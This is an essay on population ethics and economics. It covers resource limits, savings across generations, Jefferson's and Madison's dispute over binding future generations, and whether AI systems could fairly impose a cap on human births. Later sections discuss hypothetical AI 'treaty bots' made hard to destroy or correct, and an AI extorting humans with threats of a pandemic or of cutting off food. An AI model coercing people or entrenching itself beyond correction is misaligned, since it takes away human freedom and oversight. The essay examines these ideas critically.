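In a Cobb-Douglas model, capital and labour can replace almost any amount of natural resources, which gives absurd results over long periods. Suppose the world's energy supply stays at its present level while the population grows by 1 per cent a year. After a little over 300 years, the average supply per person would fall from 2,100 watts to about 100, roughly what a human body uses in food. If resources earn 5 per cent of income, people in the model are only 14 per cent poorer. In reality, the whole energy supply would barely equal the energy in people's food, leaving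 nothing for heating, transport or growing the food. Eden and Kuruc say they have little confidence in the model for populations far larger than today's.

How soon the formula fails depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can use one input in place of another. It is 1 in a Cobb-Douglas economy and 0 when inputs must be used in fixed proportions. If it is below 1, natural resources' share of income rises as they become scarcer relative to labour and capital.

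Eden and Kuruc calculate that this share would have to rise about tenfold, from 3 to 30 per cent, to cancel the benefit of additional ideas. Halving the use of natural resources relative to labour and capital would raise it that much only if the elasticity were about 0.2 or less, which they consider far from what the data suggest. But steady population growth can reduce resources per person by much more than half. Even with an elasticity of 0.5, the share would reach 30 per cent once each person had a fourteenth of the original amount, which would take about 265 years at 1 per cent growth. The share would keep rising towards 100 per cent, and the productivity growth needed to keep incomes steady would rise towards 1 per cent a year.

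Productivity in making physical necessities cannot rise forever. A solar panel cannot deliver more energy than it receives from light, and people need to eat. If technology lowered each person's needs from the 10 kilowatts assumed earlier to 100 watts, a reserve could support a hundred times as many people, but population growth of 1 per cent a year would use up that gain in about 460 years.

Some goods have no such limit. Any number of people can enjoy the same song, so a society that had reached its physical limits could still become richer in music or mathematics. But once the supply of food and energy could no longer increase, each person's share would fall as fast as the population grew. Saving more would not help, because another solar panel is useless when existing panels already catch all the light.

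### Choosing savings and births together

Below that ceiling, the same savings can support more people or make a constant population richer. In the earlier example, saving 4 per cent of income for 30 years would equip a population 35 per cent larger as well as the present one is equipped, or give each member of a constant population roughly a third more capital. The economist Lane therefore compares whole sequences of savings and population sizes in a monograph on this subject. The choice between these sequences depends partly on whether one takes a person-affecting view or the total view.

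The British economist Partha Dasgupta thinks contracts such as Rawls's are of little use for this choice. *Population, consumption and resources* (Dasgupta 1997) distinguishes future people, who will exist, from potential people, who may never exist and so cannot be parties to any contract. The veil of ignorance does not remove the difficulty, because everyone behind it already exists. They would want their predecessors to have saved a great deal and to have had few other children, and nobody represents the people who would never be born as a result. This is a defect only if not being born is a loss, and on person-affecting views it is not.

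Dasgupta proposes a "generation-relative" ethics in which each generation chooses its consumption and its number of children from its own standpoint. Maskin's *Commentary on Partha Dasgupta's Birth and Death* explains that people now alive may then give less weight to people who are not. The Overpopulation Project reports that Dasgupta's later estimates of the best world population range from 0.5 to 5 billion, all well below today's. Eden and Kuruc object that a related model by Dasgupta and two colleagues omits every way more people could raise incomes. In today's economy, that omission makes the case for a smaller population look stronger than it is.

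If a generation decides to grow, someone must provide the additional capital. In *Justice and the costs of children*, Olsaretti argues that this need for capital connects equality between generations with the dispute over what parents should pay. If everyone in every generation has a claim to equal resources, parents may not pass on the costs of "any and all children they choose to have".

Suppose two couples each own capital worth 100. One couple has two children and the other has four. The six children need 300 in total for each to have 50, as each parent did, but the couples have only 200. The larger family could save the missing 100, or each couple could save 50, in which case the smaller family would pay for part of the larger one. If nobody saves and the children share equally, each child gets about 33. Equality between generations rules out this shortfall but is compatible with either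 way of saving. In *Egalitarian Justice, Population Size and Parents' Responsibility for the Costs of Children*, Olsaretti rejects the view that parents must provide for all their children alone.

### Whether having fewer children can count as saving

If each generation has a duty to maintain capital per head, it can meet the part of that duty that comes from population growth by having fewer children. If the second couple in the example had also had two children, the 200 would have been enough for everybody. Likewise, a society that keeps its population constant does not have to save the 4 per cent of income that 1 per cent growth would require.

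This does not excuse childless people from contributing. Suppose one couple has four children, another has none, and each couple again owns 100. The population has not grown, so nobody has to add to the total. But each child can have 50 only if the childless couple leaves its capital to the other couple's children. If it spends everything, each child gets 25.

Small populations do not always use resources carefully either. Eden and Kuruc mention that very small bands of early humans seem to have hunted more than half of the large mammals outside Africa to extinction. A small generation could also exhaust a reserve's minerals or ruin its soil, leaving its few children with less than their parents had.

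Some of what people inherit also costs as much to maintain for a small population as for a large one. A country with half as many people needs the same sea walls and medical textbooks. In Eden and Kuruc's model, people forget ideas or stop using them unless someone preserves them, and halving the population would lower the productivity it can sustain by about 19 per cent. Machines that preserved and applied knowledge could prevent much of that loss.

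A duty to save a certain amount for each member of the next generation would let a generation that had no children use up everything. No later people would exist to object, but Rawls would have had reason to, since he understood society as cooperation that continues across generations. Less extreme cases also raise the non-identity problem, but a duty to leave each person enough for a decent life largely avoids it.

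A generation that wants to grow can meet its duty by saving more, but only until productivity reaches its physical ceiling. After that, if the population grew by 1 per cent a year, even people who saved half their income would leave each member of the next generation with about a quarter less land and energy.

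## Whether one generation may bind later ones to a population limit

A generation that cannot leave enough capital for a larger one might instead try to limit the size of later generations. People alive today could sign a treaty that guaranteed humans a share of the world's resources and permanently limited their population. Within a century, at today's lifespans, nearly everyone living under the limit would be someone who had never agreed to it.

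### Jefferson's nineteen years

Thomas Jefferson thought nobody had yet asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, written in September 1789, he argued that it does not. He wrote that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, meaning they may use it and take what it yields, but may not use it up or burden it with debts for those who follow.

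Suppose the French of Louis XV's time had borrowed from bankers in Genoa, agreeing to pay no interest for 19 years and then 12⅝ per cent a year forever. (That is roughly the yearly interest on a 5 per cent loan after 19 years of unpaid interest has been added to the debt.) If they had spent the money on themselves and left their successors to pay, Jefferson thought the successors would owe nothing.

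Jefferson calculated the 19 years from a mortality table by the French naturalist Buffon. If 23,994 people are born every year and die at the ages in the table, the society has 617,703 members, of whom 348,417 are over 21. Half of those adults will be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. He concluded that every law and constitution expires after that time, and that enforcing one for longer is an act of force and not of right.

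Jefferson denied that the power to repeal old laws was as good as giving laws an end date. A majority that wants repeal has to overcome factions, bribery and unequal representation, whereas a law with an end date lapses unless its supporters renew it.

A population limit would break his rule in two ways, because he held that the living are masters of their own persons as well as of the earth. But the rule depends on people dying. If everyone lived to exactly 80, half of the adults would be dead after about 30 years. If everyone lived to 1,000, it would take about 490 years, and if nobody died, the treaty would never lapse. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) notes more generally that death has so far limited how long any set of rulers or values lasts.

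A population cap strengthens the effect. Suppose today's 8.3 billion people agree to a limit of 10 billion and then stop dying. At most 1.7 billion others can join them, so the original generation permanently keeps at least 83 per cent of the votes.

### Madison's reply

Madison replied the following February, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, that nature gives the living a title only to the earth in its natural state. The dead improved it, and people who enjoy the improvements owe something in return. A debt that paid for repelling an invader, for example, benefits people not yet born, and 19 years may be too short to repay it. Madison thought the dead should not charge the living more than they had advanced to them, and he admitted that few inherited burdens would meet this standard.

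He also saw practical dangers. A country whose constitution expired might be left with no government. Property would lose value as the expiry date approached, because ownership depends on laws. People would also fight over which laws to renew.

Madison's last argument concerned consent. Jefferson assumed that a majority may bind a minority, but Madison thought people must first agree to that rule. Those who come of age later can only agree tacitly, by not objecting. Without tacit assent, each new adult would have to accept majority rule expressly, or everyone would have to approve every law again.

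Madison's argument from tacit assent is a good reply to someone who thinks that no unchosen rule can bind. It gives less support to a permanent population limit, because silence is poor evidence of assent when objecting could not change anything. Madison also hoped legislators would keep Jefferson's principle in mind as a restraint on unjust burdens.

### Ulysses and his crew

Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any later order to release him. Many writers have defended constitutions in the same way, as a people's protection against its own future folly. In *Ulysses Unbound*, the political theorist Jon Elster quotes an early version of this argument from Spinoza, who observed that the Persians worshipped their kings as gods but gave them no power to repeal established laws.

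The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks the comparison with Ulysses fails. Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, sets out Waldron's two main objections. Ulysses at the mast is out of his mind, but a later majority that rejects the founders' view may just disagree with them. Also, Ulysses's crew follow an exact order, while judges have to interpret vague principles, so the judges' own opinions end up governing. Waldron adds that a passing panic calls only for a delay. A couple in 2300 who want three children are not out of their minds, and a delay of a year or two would not change what they want.

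Kis replies that clear-headed people also have reason to bind themselves. He builds on Stephen Holmes, who asked in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988) how government by consent can allow an earlier convention to settle matters in advance. According to Kis, Holmes answers that a crowd cannot decide anything until it has a procedure, so founders who entrench one enable later people to act together. This argument supports fixing the method by which humanity sets its population limit much more strongly than it supports fixing the number.

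Elster came to doubt the comparison he had helped popularise. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* (Elster, 2000) to the same book, he recalls the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip's criticism that political actors only ever try to tie other people's hands, never their own. Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view, and he points out that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears. The criticism applies well to a population treaty, since signatories who have already had their children would be restricting only other people.

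The American legal scholar Jed Rubenfeld offers a different defence in *Freedom and Time*. He holds that a nation governs itself by making commitments and living up to them over time, rather than by following whatever its present majority wants. He too rejects the comparison with Ulysses, because living Americans did not tie themselves to anything. In his view the constitution binds them because the American people continues to exist while its members change. Chemerinsky, in a review of the book, finds serious problems in many key steps of the argument.

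### Four reasons why descendants might be bound

**Inherited benefit.** Descendants who lived on the guaranteed share would owe something for it by Madison's test. How much depends on what they would have had without the treaty. If AI systems would have taken everything, the descendants owe the signers for the whole share. If humans would have kept just as much, the descendants owe nothing, and the limit cannot be justified as repayment. The debt may also be smaller because part of the share would be sunlight and minerals, which Madison agreed already belong to the living. The main objection is that the descendants never asked for the benefit and could not turn it down, whereas an heir can refuse an estate whose debts exceed its assets. Providing a benefit that people cannot refuse may justify asking them for payment, but it hardly justifies letting the giver decide how many children they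 have.

**Membership of a continuing people.** Groups can inherit commitments. Germany made its last payment on bonds arising from First World War reparations in 2010, when almost nobody alive in 1918 was still living. But Germans can renegotiate debts through their parliament, and they can emigrate, whereas humanity has no common government and nobody can leave humanity. Also, if descendants are bound because they are the same people that made the commitment, they are also entitled to change it, so Rubenfeld's idea supports a limit that lasts until humanity amends it.

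A population limit might bind later generations if they would reasonably have accepted it. People who did not know which generation they would belong to might accept a limit so that no generation went hungry. Whether they would accept a particular limit depends on how fair the original bargain was. The usual objection is that people are not bound by an agreement they would have made but did not. A woman who would have sold her car for a fair price is still free to keep it. People who did not know their generation would also know nothing about later technology, so they would have little reason to accept a limit that nobody could revise.

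**Taking the benefit while rejecting the burden.** Someone who draws on the share all her life and has six children, while her neighbours stop at two, seems to exploit their restraint. This is the most persuasive of the four grounds because it rests on what she does rather than on what her ancestors signed. The philosopher David Hume made the classic objection to such arguments in 1748. A man carried aboard a ship while asleep does not consent to the captain's authority by staying, since he could leave only by jumping into the sea. A woman with no food except what the share provides is in much the same position. The argument applies to her only if she has a tolerable way to live outside the treaty.

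### Why a limit on births is a hard case

Only particular people can comply with a birth limit, during the years in which they could have a child, whereas anyone can pay a debt, in instalments if necessary. If the authorities decide in 2100 that the limit was too strict, they cannot return those years to a woman who is already 60, though they could refund money that an earlier government should not have collected.

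People who are never born because of the limit cannot object to it, so objections have to come from would-be parents or from children who wanted a brother or sister.

People born under the limit face the non-identity problem. A woman born in 2300 cannot say that signing the agreement left her worse off, since without it she would almost certainly never have existed. But she can object to its enforcement, because if the authorities lifted the limit now, she would still exist and could have the child she wants. Similarly, a man whose parents met in a prison camp may owe his life to the camp, but that gives the guards no right to keep him there.

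A birth limit also affects who will later vote on it. Children often share their parents' views about family size, and communities that favour large families would be smaller under the limit than without it. A later majority in favour of keeping the limit might therefore result partly from the limit itself.

### Ordinary treaties and treaty bots

Most treaties include some way to exit. A state may leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) suggests that the review provision may have made the treaty possible, since the signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be.

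Even a rule that can't legally be changed depends on people continuing to obey it. Levinson (2011) asks why a device for securing a political commitment should be any more stable than the commitment itself. A court can uphold a constitution only while enough officials and citizens obey the court. If nearly everyone came to hate a population limit, it would probably collapse regardless of its wording.

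That might no longer be true if the enforcers were treaty bots, Bostrom and Shulman's term for AI systems built to enforce an agreement permanently. *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes how the parties could train an AI system to understand the text and have the goal of upholding it, then give it control over police and military machines. They would store copies in several places so that nobody could destroy them all, and periodically reload the original to check that its successors had not drifted from its goals.

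A treaty bot is more like Ulysses' crew than a court is, because its order, "No more than 10 billion living humans," is nearly exact, at least until someone has to decide whether an uploaded mind counts. But the crew untied Ulysses once the ship had passed the island, while a bot with permanent orders would never release anyone from the limit.

Humans would also find it hard to trust such a bot. Bostrom and Shulman describe two ways for rivals to build one. They can build it together so that both understand it, but this fails if one side hides flaws that the other cannot detect. Or the less skilled side can design it and the more skilled side can inspect it, but this fails if the less skilled side cannot build anything capable enough. Humans would be the less skilled side in a treaty with superintelligent AI systems, so both methods could fail.

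Bostrom and Shulman themselves advise against making many specific permanent choices early, especially any that might remove the will to reverse them. A population treaty could remove that will if parents or officials became able to choose children's preferences, which *Persistent Path-Dependence* considers likely with enough technology. If they designed people in each generation to want only one child, every generation might vote for the limit, but their votes would not show whether it was justified.

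But enforcement by AI need not be permanent. A treaty bot could just as well protect the right to leave, which the weaker party needs most. Forethought's proposal for AI guards on space probes lets legitimate authorities update the guards' rules, for instance after a vote. Forethought acknowledges that rules that are too hard to change may block moral progress, but if they are too easy to change, anyone who wants to escape them may rewrite them.

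### The case for temporary terms

The philosopher William MacAskill takes up Jefferson's idea in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). Because AI systems could enforce commitments indefinitely, he proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire after a set period, such as 20 years, unless people reauthorise them. He thinks this matters most for questions that nobody yet knows enough to decide well, such as the rights of AI systems and the use of space. A population limit that depends on forecasts of fertility and technology over centuries seems to be another such case.

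His precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began in the 1960s under interim agreements. Negotiations for definitive agreements began after five years, and those agreements came into force four years later. Countries other than the United States were more willing to join because the first terms were temporary.

MacAskill warns in *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025) that short periods of entrenchment can turn into longer ones. This happened with India's freeze on the distribution of parliamentary seats.

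A more serious objection for humans is that the stronger side gains at every renewal. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* gives an example in which two great powers each have an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources or with 1. If every tenfold increase is worth the same to them, each values the gamble no more than a guaranteed 100 units, so both would much prefer to agree on 5,000 each. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to offer the other anything. AI systems might be far stronger 20 years after signing, and humans would then have very little to bargain with when renegotiating their livelihood.

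The answer may be to make humanity's share of resources permanent and only the population limit subject to renewal. The other side would then need some protection, because it would remain bound to honour the share even if humans withdrew their promise to limit population.

### A renewal clause worked through

Suppose the treaty limits humanity to 10 billion people, who all live to 80, and outsiders guarantee each of them two minimum incomes a year. The population has reached the limit, so the outsiders pay 20 billion minimum incomes a year. Every 20 years, all adults vote on whether to keep the limit. Adulthood begins at 18, so everyone gets a vote by 38, when most women can still have a child. MacAskill mentions that a term could instead run until computers had done a certain amount of work. That would suit fast digital minds, but the term could expire before humans had time to debate the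 limit.

If people stopped dying, a simple majority vote would leave the decision with the original signatories. The clause could therefore also require a majority of those born since the signing to agree to keep the limit. A minority of the population could then end it, and the signatories would bear part of the burden.

The clause also has to say what happens if nobody holds the vote. Madison's worry about gaps between governments is serious here, because no later law can undo births that occur during a gap in the limit. Jefferson's worry is also serious, because officials who liked the limit could keep it by never calling a vote. The limit could continue for one more year and then lapse if there was still no vote.

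The hardest question is what happens to the share if humans vote to leave. The table compares incomes under four rules, in multiples of the minimum, assuming that the population then grows by 1 per cent a year. Under the last rule, people alive at the vote keep their two minimum incomes for life, and each year's newborns divide the claims of those who have died.

| Rule after leaving | People alive at the vote | Children born in the first year | Children born 70 years later | Outsiders' yearly payment after 70 years |
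|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee ends | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guarantee per person continues | 2 | 2 | 2 | 40 billion |
| Total frozen and shared equally | 2, falling to 1 after 70 years | 1.98, falling to 1 | 1 | 20 billion |
| Total frozen, existing claims kept for life | 2 | 1.11 | 0.77 | 20 billion |

If the guarantee ended, people with no other income would have to vote against leaving, and if the vote to leave passed anyway, children who had no vote would lose their food along with everybody else. If it continued and covered every new person, humans would give up nothing by leaving, and outsiders would be unlikely to sign. Freezing the total avoids both problems, because humans regain control over their numbers and outsiders know the most they will ever have to provide.

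People already born have a good claim to protection, because they may have planned their lives around the guarantee. But if all of it were protected, newborns' shares would fall below the minimum after about 22 years, compared with 70 under equal sharing. If people lived to 1,000, deaths would free so few claims that children born in the first year would get less than a fifth of the minimum. It would be fairer to protect existing people's minimum and let their income above it shrink as others were born.

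Humans could later vote to restore the limit, but only at whatever population they had reached by then. If they restored it after 41 years, the population would be 15 billion. The frozen total would give each person 1.33 minimum incomes, and the outsiders would have no obligation to pay more.

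## Whether a population cap could be a fair condition of coexistence with AI

The demand for a population limit might come from the AI systems on the other side of the treaty. They could offer humans a permanent share of the world's resources on condition that no more than, say, 10 billion humans were ever alive at once. Discussions of such an offer often run together three arrangements:

- an imposed cap, where AI systems set a maximum number of humans and limit births directly, for example by issuing permits;
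- a fixed total, where humans receive a set amount of resources and decide among themselves how many people will live on it;
- mutual limits, where humans and AI systems each restrict their own multiplication.

Suppose the human reserve yields enough each year to give 20 billion people a minimum income. Under an imposed population cap, a couple who wanted a third child might need permission from an AI official. If the total income were fixed instead, they would need no outsider's permission, and outsiders would pay the same amount whether there were 10 billion humans or 30 billion. Outsiders would have a financial interest in human births only if they had promised a set amount per person or would feel obliged to help when the total ran short.

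Mutual population limits also guard against the opposite danger, that digital minds will multiply until they want the resources reserved for humans. A treaty could combine these limits with a fixed total.

### The argument for a cap

The case for letting AI systems demand a cap has three premises:

1. Nobody has to supply resources for an unlimited number of claimants.
2. If every human has a guaranteed claim and people may have as many children as they like, the number of claimants will grow without limit.
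3. A limit on births is the least restrictive way to prevent this.

Nobody can plausibly be required to meet unlimited claims, since every supplier has finite resources. But a right to refuse further resources is much narrower than a right to control births. An employer may decline to raise a worker's pay each time she has a child, but may not make contraception a term of her contract. The argument also assumes that AI systems supply the resources. If humans own the resources reserved for them, nobody is supplying them, although owning a fixed amount would not entitle humans to more as their numbers grew.

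The premise about births overlooks that people who are free to have many children may not have them. Most people today are allowed to have as many children as they like, yet two thirds live in countries where fertility is too low to prevent depopulation, according to Geruso and Spears (2023). *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* describes several ways a population might stay below its limits without a cap. In one, the ideas that spread best are those that lead people to spend their time and money promoting them instead of raising children. Genes that made people resist such ideas would also spread, so it is unclear whether this would limit population growth. Other scenarios in the paper, such as regular wars and epidemics, are worse than most caps.

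*Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that reproductive restraint would last. Once a single lineage reproduces exponentially, even beings with no interest in reproduction have to compete with it for resources. This is a reasonable warning about the very long run, but nobody has shown that restraint would fail.

The claim that a limit on births is the least restrictive remedy is the weakest of the three. In theory, a fixed total of resources for humanity protects the outsiders completely without interfering in anyone's family. The best reply is that the outsiders might not be able to hold to that total. If human children went hungry while AI systems held 9,999 times as many resources, AI systems that cared about people would probably give more, and humans who expected this would have less reason to limit their families. Indifferent AI systems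 would not have this problem, so the case for a cap is stronger if AI systems care about human welfare. But caring systems would also consider the loss to people who wanted children, and they could attach conditions to extra help when it was needed instead of restricting births from the start.

### Babies from garden debris

Shulman and Bostrom defend limits on digital copying by imagining humans who could make a baby from garden debris every few minutes. At one baby every five minutes, one person could make about 105,000 in a year, and 79,000 such people could double the world's population. Even if few people had babies this way, those without the means to support them could bankrupt any welfare system. Bonds or permits could prevent this. Similarly, Shulman and Bostrom expect that if people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would change to stop whoever could afford the most clones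 from winning elections. A person might have to share one vote with all their copies.

They infer that if such rules would be acceptable for humans with these powers, similar rules may be acceptable for digital minds, which would actually have the powers. The inference relies on their principle that a being's material and origin do not affect its moral status. A limit on digital copying is not prejudice against machines if humans in the same position would also have to accept it.

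Limits on reproduction for digital minds would not justify the same limits for ordinary humans, because the reason for them is that digital minds can be copied quickly and with little effort. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein note that people often regard reproduction as a fundamental human right. Salib and Goldstein would deny that right to AI systems, since raising a child takes years of effort and copying software takes almost none. Their stated aim is to keep humans safe, so they are not neutral between the two sides. But Bostrom and Shulman, who give much more weight to the interests of digital minds, also think that easy copying may require different rules for otherwise equivalent minds. They compare this to campaign finance laws, which may restrict a billionaire's political spending without affecting most voters.

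Because humans and digital minds differ, one group may also need rights that the other does not. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a digital person might need a right to leave certain conditions permanently, because someone could otherwise restart them from a saved copy. Humans do not currently need this right.

Part of the inference does apply to ordinary humans. A shared fund fails if people create claimants faster than it can grow, and humans who had nearly filled their reserve would face the same problem. But slow growth allows gentler remedies. If a reserve has room for twice the present population, people whose numbers grow by 1 per cent a year have 70 years to notice the problem, argue about it and try voluntary measures. Reactor owners could fill the same reserve in a year. An official can also switch off a reactor without touching anybody, whereas enforcing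 a limit on pregnancies may lead to force against women's bodies.

### Whether property rights could replace limits

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) proposes letting AI agents own property and make contracts, which would give them less reason to deceive or attack humans. A reader, Kaspar Brandner, objected that AI agents with rights would soon fill the world and gain more and more rights until humans had lost most of their wealth and power.

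Barnett replied that if this was a Malthusian worry, it applied to humans and AI systems alike. At 1 per cent a year, the human population would multiply more than 10^43 times in 10,000 years, so only the timing differs. He suggested two remedies, coordinated limits on the numbers of both groups and strong property rights, under which scarcity would make new beings more expensive to support and so discourage people from creating them. He added that newcomers also bring inventions and trade, which can make existing people richer even while their share of total wealth falls.

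Brandner agreed that limits should cover humans, but wanted stricter ones for AI agents. He did not think property rights could replace these limits, because an agent's creator may be able to leave most of the long-term cost to society. For example, a company could create an AI worker, earn 50 units from its labour, then release it with a right to a basic income of 1 unit a year. After 50 years, the public would have paid out as much as the company gained, and the payments would continue.

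This disagreement depends largely on whether new beings have a safety net. If a new being has a claim only on its creator, high prices will discourage creators much as Barnett expects, but a being whose creator runs out of money may starve. If every new being is entitled to a minimum, Brandner is right that the creator does not pay the full cost, unless the law also requires the creator to provide an endowment. Another reader suggested giving AI agents only negative rights, such as a right to own property, with no claim to housing, health care or cash. That would protect a public fund from AI copying, but few people would accept the same rule for babies.

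Brandner later conceded that a growing AI population might make existing humans richer in absolute terms. He still objected that people also want freedom, and could end up in a comfortable cage they could never leave. A birth limit imposed by AI systems would clearly restrict freedom in the way he feared.

### Why AI copying would strain a shared fund first

A basic income shared equally with digital minds would soon fall below human subsistence if they spent it on copying themselves. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman adds that natural selection would push the payment lower still. The AI systems that copied themselves most would make up a growing share of the population, until the payment fell to what the cheapest eligible AI needs to survive.

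Suppose 10 billion humans and a million digital minds equally share a fund worth 20 billion minimum human incomes a year. If only the humans multiplied, at 1 per cent a year, each payment would take about 70 years to fall to the human minimum. If the digital minds doubled every month, it would take about 13 months. If each digital mind could live on a thousandth of what a human needs, they could keep multiplying for another 11 months, until every claimant received a thousandth of the human minimum.

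Dividing the fund by need or benefit would not help the humans. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the money would then go to the digital minds that cost least to keep alive.

The number of digital minds could not keep doubling every month without new hardware, and Caviola and Saad note that a shortage of capital might slow growth once there were many of them. Governments could also ban their production, limit its rate or require monitoring. But the expense of monitoring might not slow growth until the number of digital minds was already large.

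Separate funds would be a simpler protection. Shulman suggests giving existing humans pensions or an endowment that later governments could not tax away. Copying would then reduce the income of other digital minds but not of humans. The arrangement would have to be extremely stable, because a digital mind running a million times faster than a human brain would experience a million years in each calendar year.

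### Need, proportion and gentler means

Human rights law has tests for when a government may limit a right. Temple Law School's *United Nation Cybercrime Treaty Negotiations* describes the Siracusa Principles, which international law experts adopted in 1984 for the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. A limit must have a basis in law, respond to a pressing need, pursue a legitimate aim and be proportionate to that aim. People must be able to challenge abuse of the limit, and governments may not use harsher means than they need. The state bears the burden of justifying a limit, according to UN ECOSOC's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation of Provisions*.

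The experts were writing about states, but the same tests are a sensible starting point for a treaty with AI systems. The burden of proof should fall on whoever wants the cap. To show a real need, they would have to show that the projected growth is likely, over a period short enough for useful forecasts. Calculating when the reserve would fill at a constant growth rate is not enough.

Proportionality concerns how many wanted births a limit prevents. If women would choose to have 2.3 children on average, a policy that brings the average down to 2.1 prevents about one birth in twelve. A uniform limit of one child per woman would prevent more than half of wanted births and make the population shrink, even though a cap requires only that it stop growing.

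Gentler alternatives to a cap include schooling, contraception and payments to people who choose small families. The outsiders could also take measures of their own, such as enlarging the reserve. A test that counted only sacrifices by would-be parents would make a cap look necessary much too soon.

### Reciprocity between humans and AI systems

If AI systems limited human births while copying themselves freely, they would be asking humans to accept a burden they refused to bear. But identical rules for both sides would not treat them equally either. If both froze their numbers when they signed an agreement, the result would depend on how many copies the AI systems had already made. If both could grow by 1 per cent a year, a mind that thought a thousand times faster than a human would experience that as 1 per cent every thousand years. Digital minds could also evade a cap on numbers by becoming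 larger or faster instead of more numerous.

Resource use is easier to compare. Humans could keep to 0.01 per cent of the total and digital minds to 99.99 per cent, and each side could use its share to support many modest lives or a few lavish ones. With both totals fixed, neither side would have to supervise the other's reproduction.

A limit on resources has to cover everyone. *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* argues that one expanding lineage is enough to restart the competition. If so, the AI systems that signed the agreement would have to restrain those that did not. Humans would have to stop their own companies from making unauthorised copies of AI systems, and stop any one human community from taking over the reserve.

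*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes rules that could help with the AI side of a population cap. A register would list every AI agent and the legal person who created it. Each copy would join the register when it is made, under a policy stating whether and how often the agent may copy itself. The proposal is meant for agents whose copies keep running after the original is shut down. Salib and Goldstein add that an AI system that owns property and makes contracts has something to lose, so courts could punish violations by fining it or barring it from certain kinds of trade.

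Digital minds might still complain that they faced strict rules on copying while humans faced none on births. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. Different rules are defensible as long as they follow from differences in how fast humans and digital minds can reproduce and the resources they need to do so. Humans who uploaded themselves and began making copies therefore could not claim the exemption.

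### Consent and threats

If 8 trillion digital minds and 8 billion humans voted jointly on the treaty, humans would cast about 0.1 per cent of the votes, so each side would have to approve it separately. Later human generations would also need a chance to revise it.

Barnett doubts that collective consent means much, since no society ever agreed to agriculture or the industrial revolution. He would weigh the costs and benefits instead. But those changes came from countless separate decisions, whereas people can vote on the text of a treaty.

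The votes of digital minds could be worth little if their designers had determined them in advance. Shulman and Bostrom consider designing digital minds to reliably support human privileges, and suggest judging this by how people would react if human children were treated similarly. Parents routinely teach children their values, but genetically engineering a child to hold particular attitudes would be much more controversial.

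Voting also means little under threat. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a war between humans and AI systems would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side could expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would gain from any peaceful division that gave them more than that. If humans had only a 5 per cent chance of winning, they could expect just 4 per cent from war, and would have reason to accept a 5 per cent share even with a harsh birth limit. Their acceptance would show that the deal was better for them than war, which is very weak evidence that it was fair. Shulman and Bostrom warn that a theory of justice based on bargaining power comes dangerously close to "might makes right".

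In the discussion under Barnett's post, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagined an AI offering not to release a pandemic if humans doubled its wealth. Both sides would be better off than if the pandemic happened, but the offer would still be extortion, and the AI could demand far more five minutes later. An AI system that threatened to cut off food unless humans accepted a population cap of 10 billion could likewise demand a cap of 5 billion later.

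A fair offer would leave humans able to survive if they refused it. Suppose humans already have a secure reserve that gives each person a minimum income, and AIs offer a second minimum income in return for a population cap. If humans refused, they would live less comfortably but still have enough to eat. They could also reject the cap without losing their bargaining position on other issues.

### An emergency and a precaution

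Suppose a reserve has room for 20 billion people and 19.6 billion are alive. If the population grows by 1 per cent a year, the reserve will be full in about two years. The need to limit growth is then real, and there is little time for schooling to change how many children people want.

The Covenant allows governments to suspend some rights, including the right to found a family, in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. They cannot suspend the ban on cruel and inhuman treatment, which the UN Human Rights Committee applies to forced abortion and sterilization. UN ECOSOC's *Siracusa Principles* limit the severity, duration and geographic scope of emergency measures to what is strictly necessary, and rule out such measures where ordinary limits on rights would be enough.

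Even in this emergency, an imposed cap might not be necessary. If the reserve is 0.01 per cent of all resources, the outsiders could support ten more years of growth by lending about 0.001 per cent. AI systems that refused such a loan while demanding a cap would fail the test of gentler means. But humans who took one loan after another without slowing their growth would in effect be claiming per-capita indexing. A fair response could combine a loan with a limit enacted by a human legislature, with an expiry date and priority for people without children.

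Suppose that 8.3 billion humans have a reserve of one ten-thousandth of the Sun's output, and the AI systems want a cap of 10 billion people as a precaution. At 1 per cent growth, the population would reach the cap in about 19 years but would not need the whole reserve for about 2,000 years. The reserve could support roughly 385 million times as many people as the cap allowed. Such a cap fails the tests of need and proportionality by a wide margin.

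Supporters of a cap could answer that limits are easier to agree on early. After 1,900 years of growth, powerful communities might have beliefs and ways of life that depended on large families. This is a serious point, but it supports agreeing early on a procedure rather than a cap. The treaty could require humans to count their population and begin deciding on a response when forecasts showed less than a century of room left. This would happen when the reserve was 37 per cent full at 1 per cent growth, or only 2 per cent full at 4 per cent growth, and would never happen if the population was shrinking.

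The same procedure would justify much earlier limits on digital minds that shared a fund. If their numbers started at a millionth of what the fund could support and doubled every month, they would reach its limit in 20 months.

### The case for refusing any cap

The best argument for refusing any cap is that it would create a dangerous power and might prevent no shortage, since population will probably fall anyway. Even a cap that never stopped a birth would need an authority with the power to monitor and restrict reproduction. The history of coercive birth control suggests that officials might abuse that power, and AI enforcers could make it much harder to take away.

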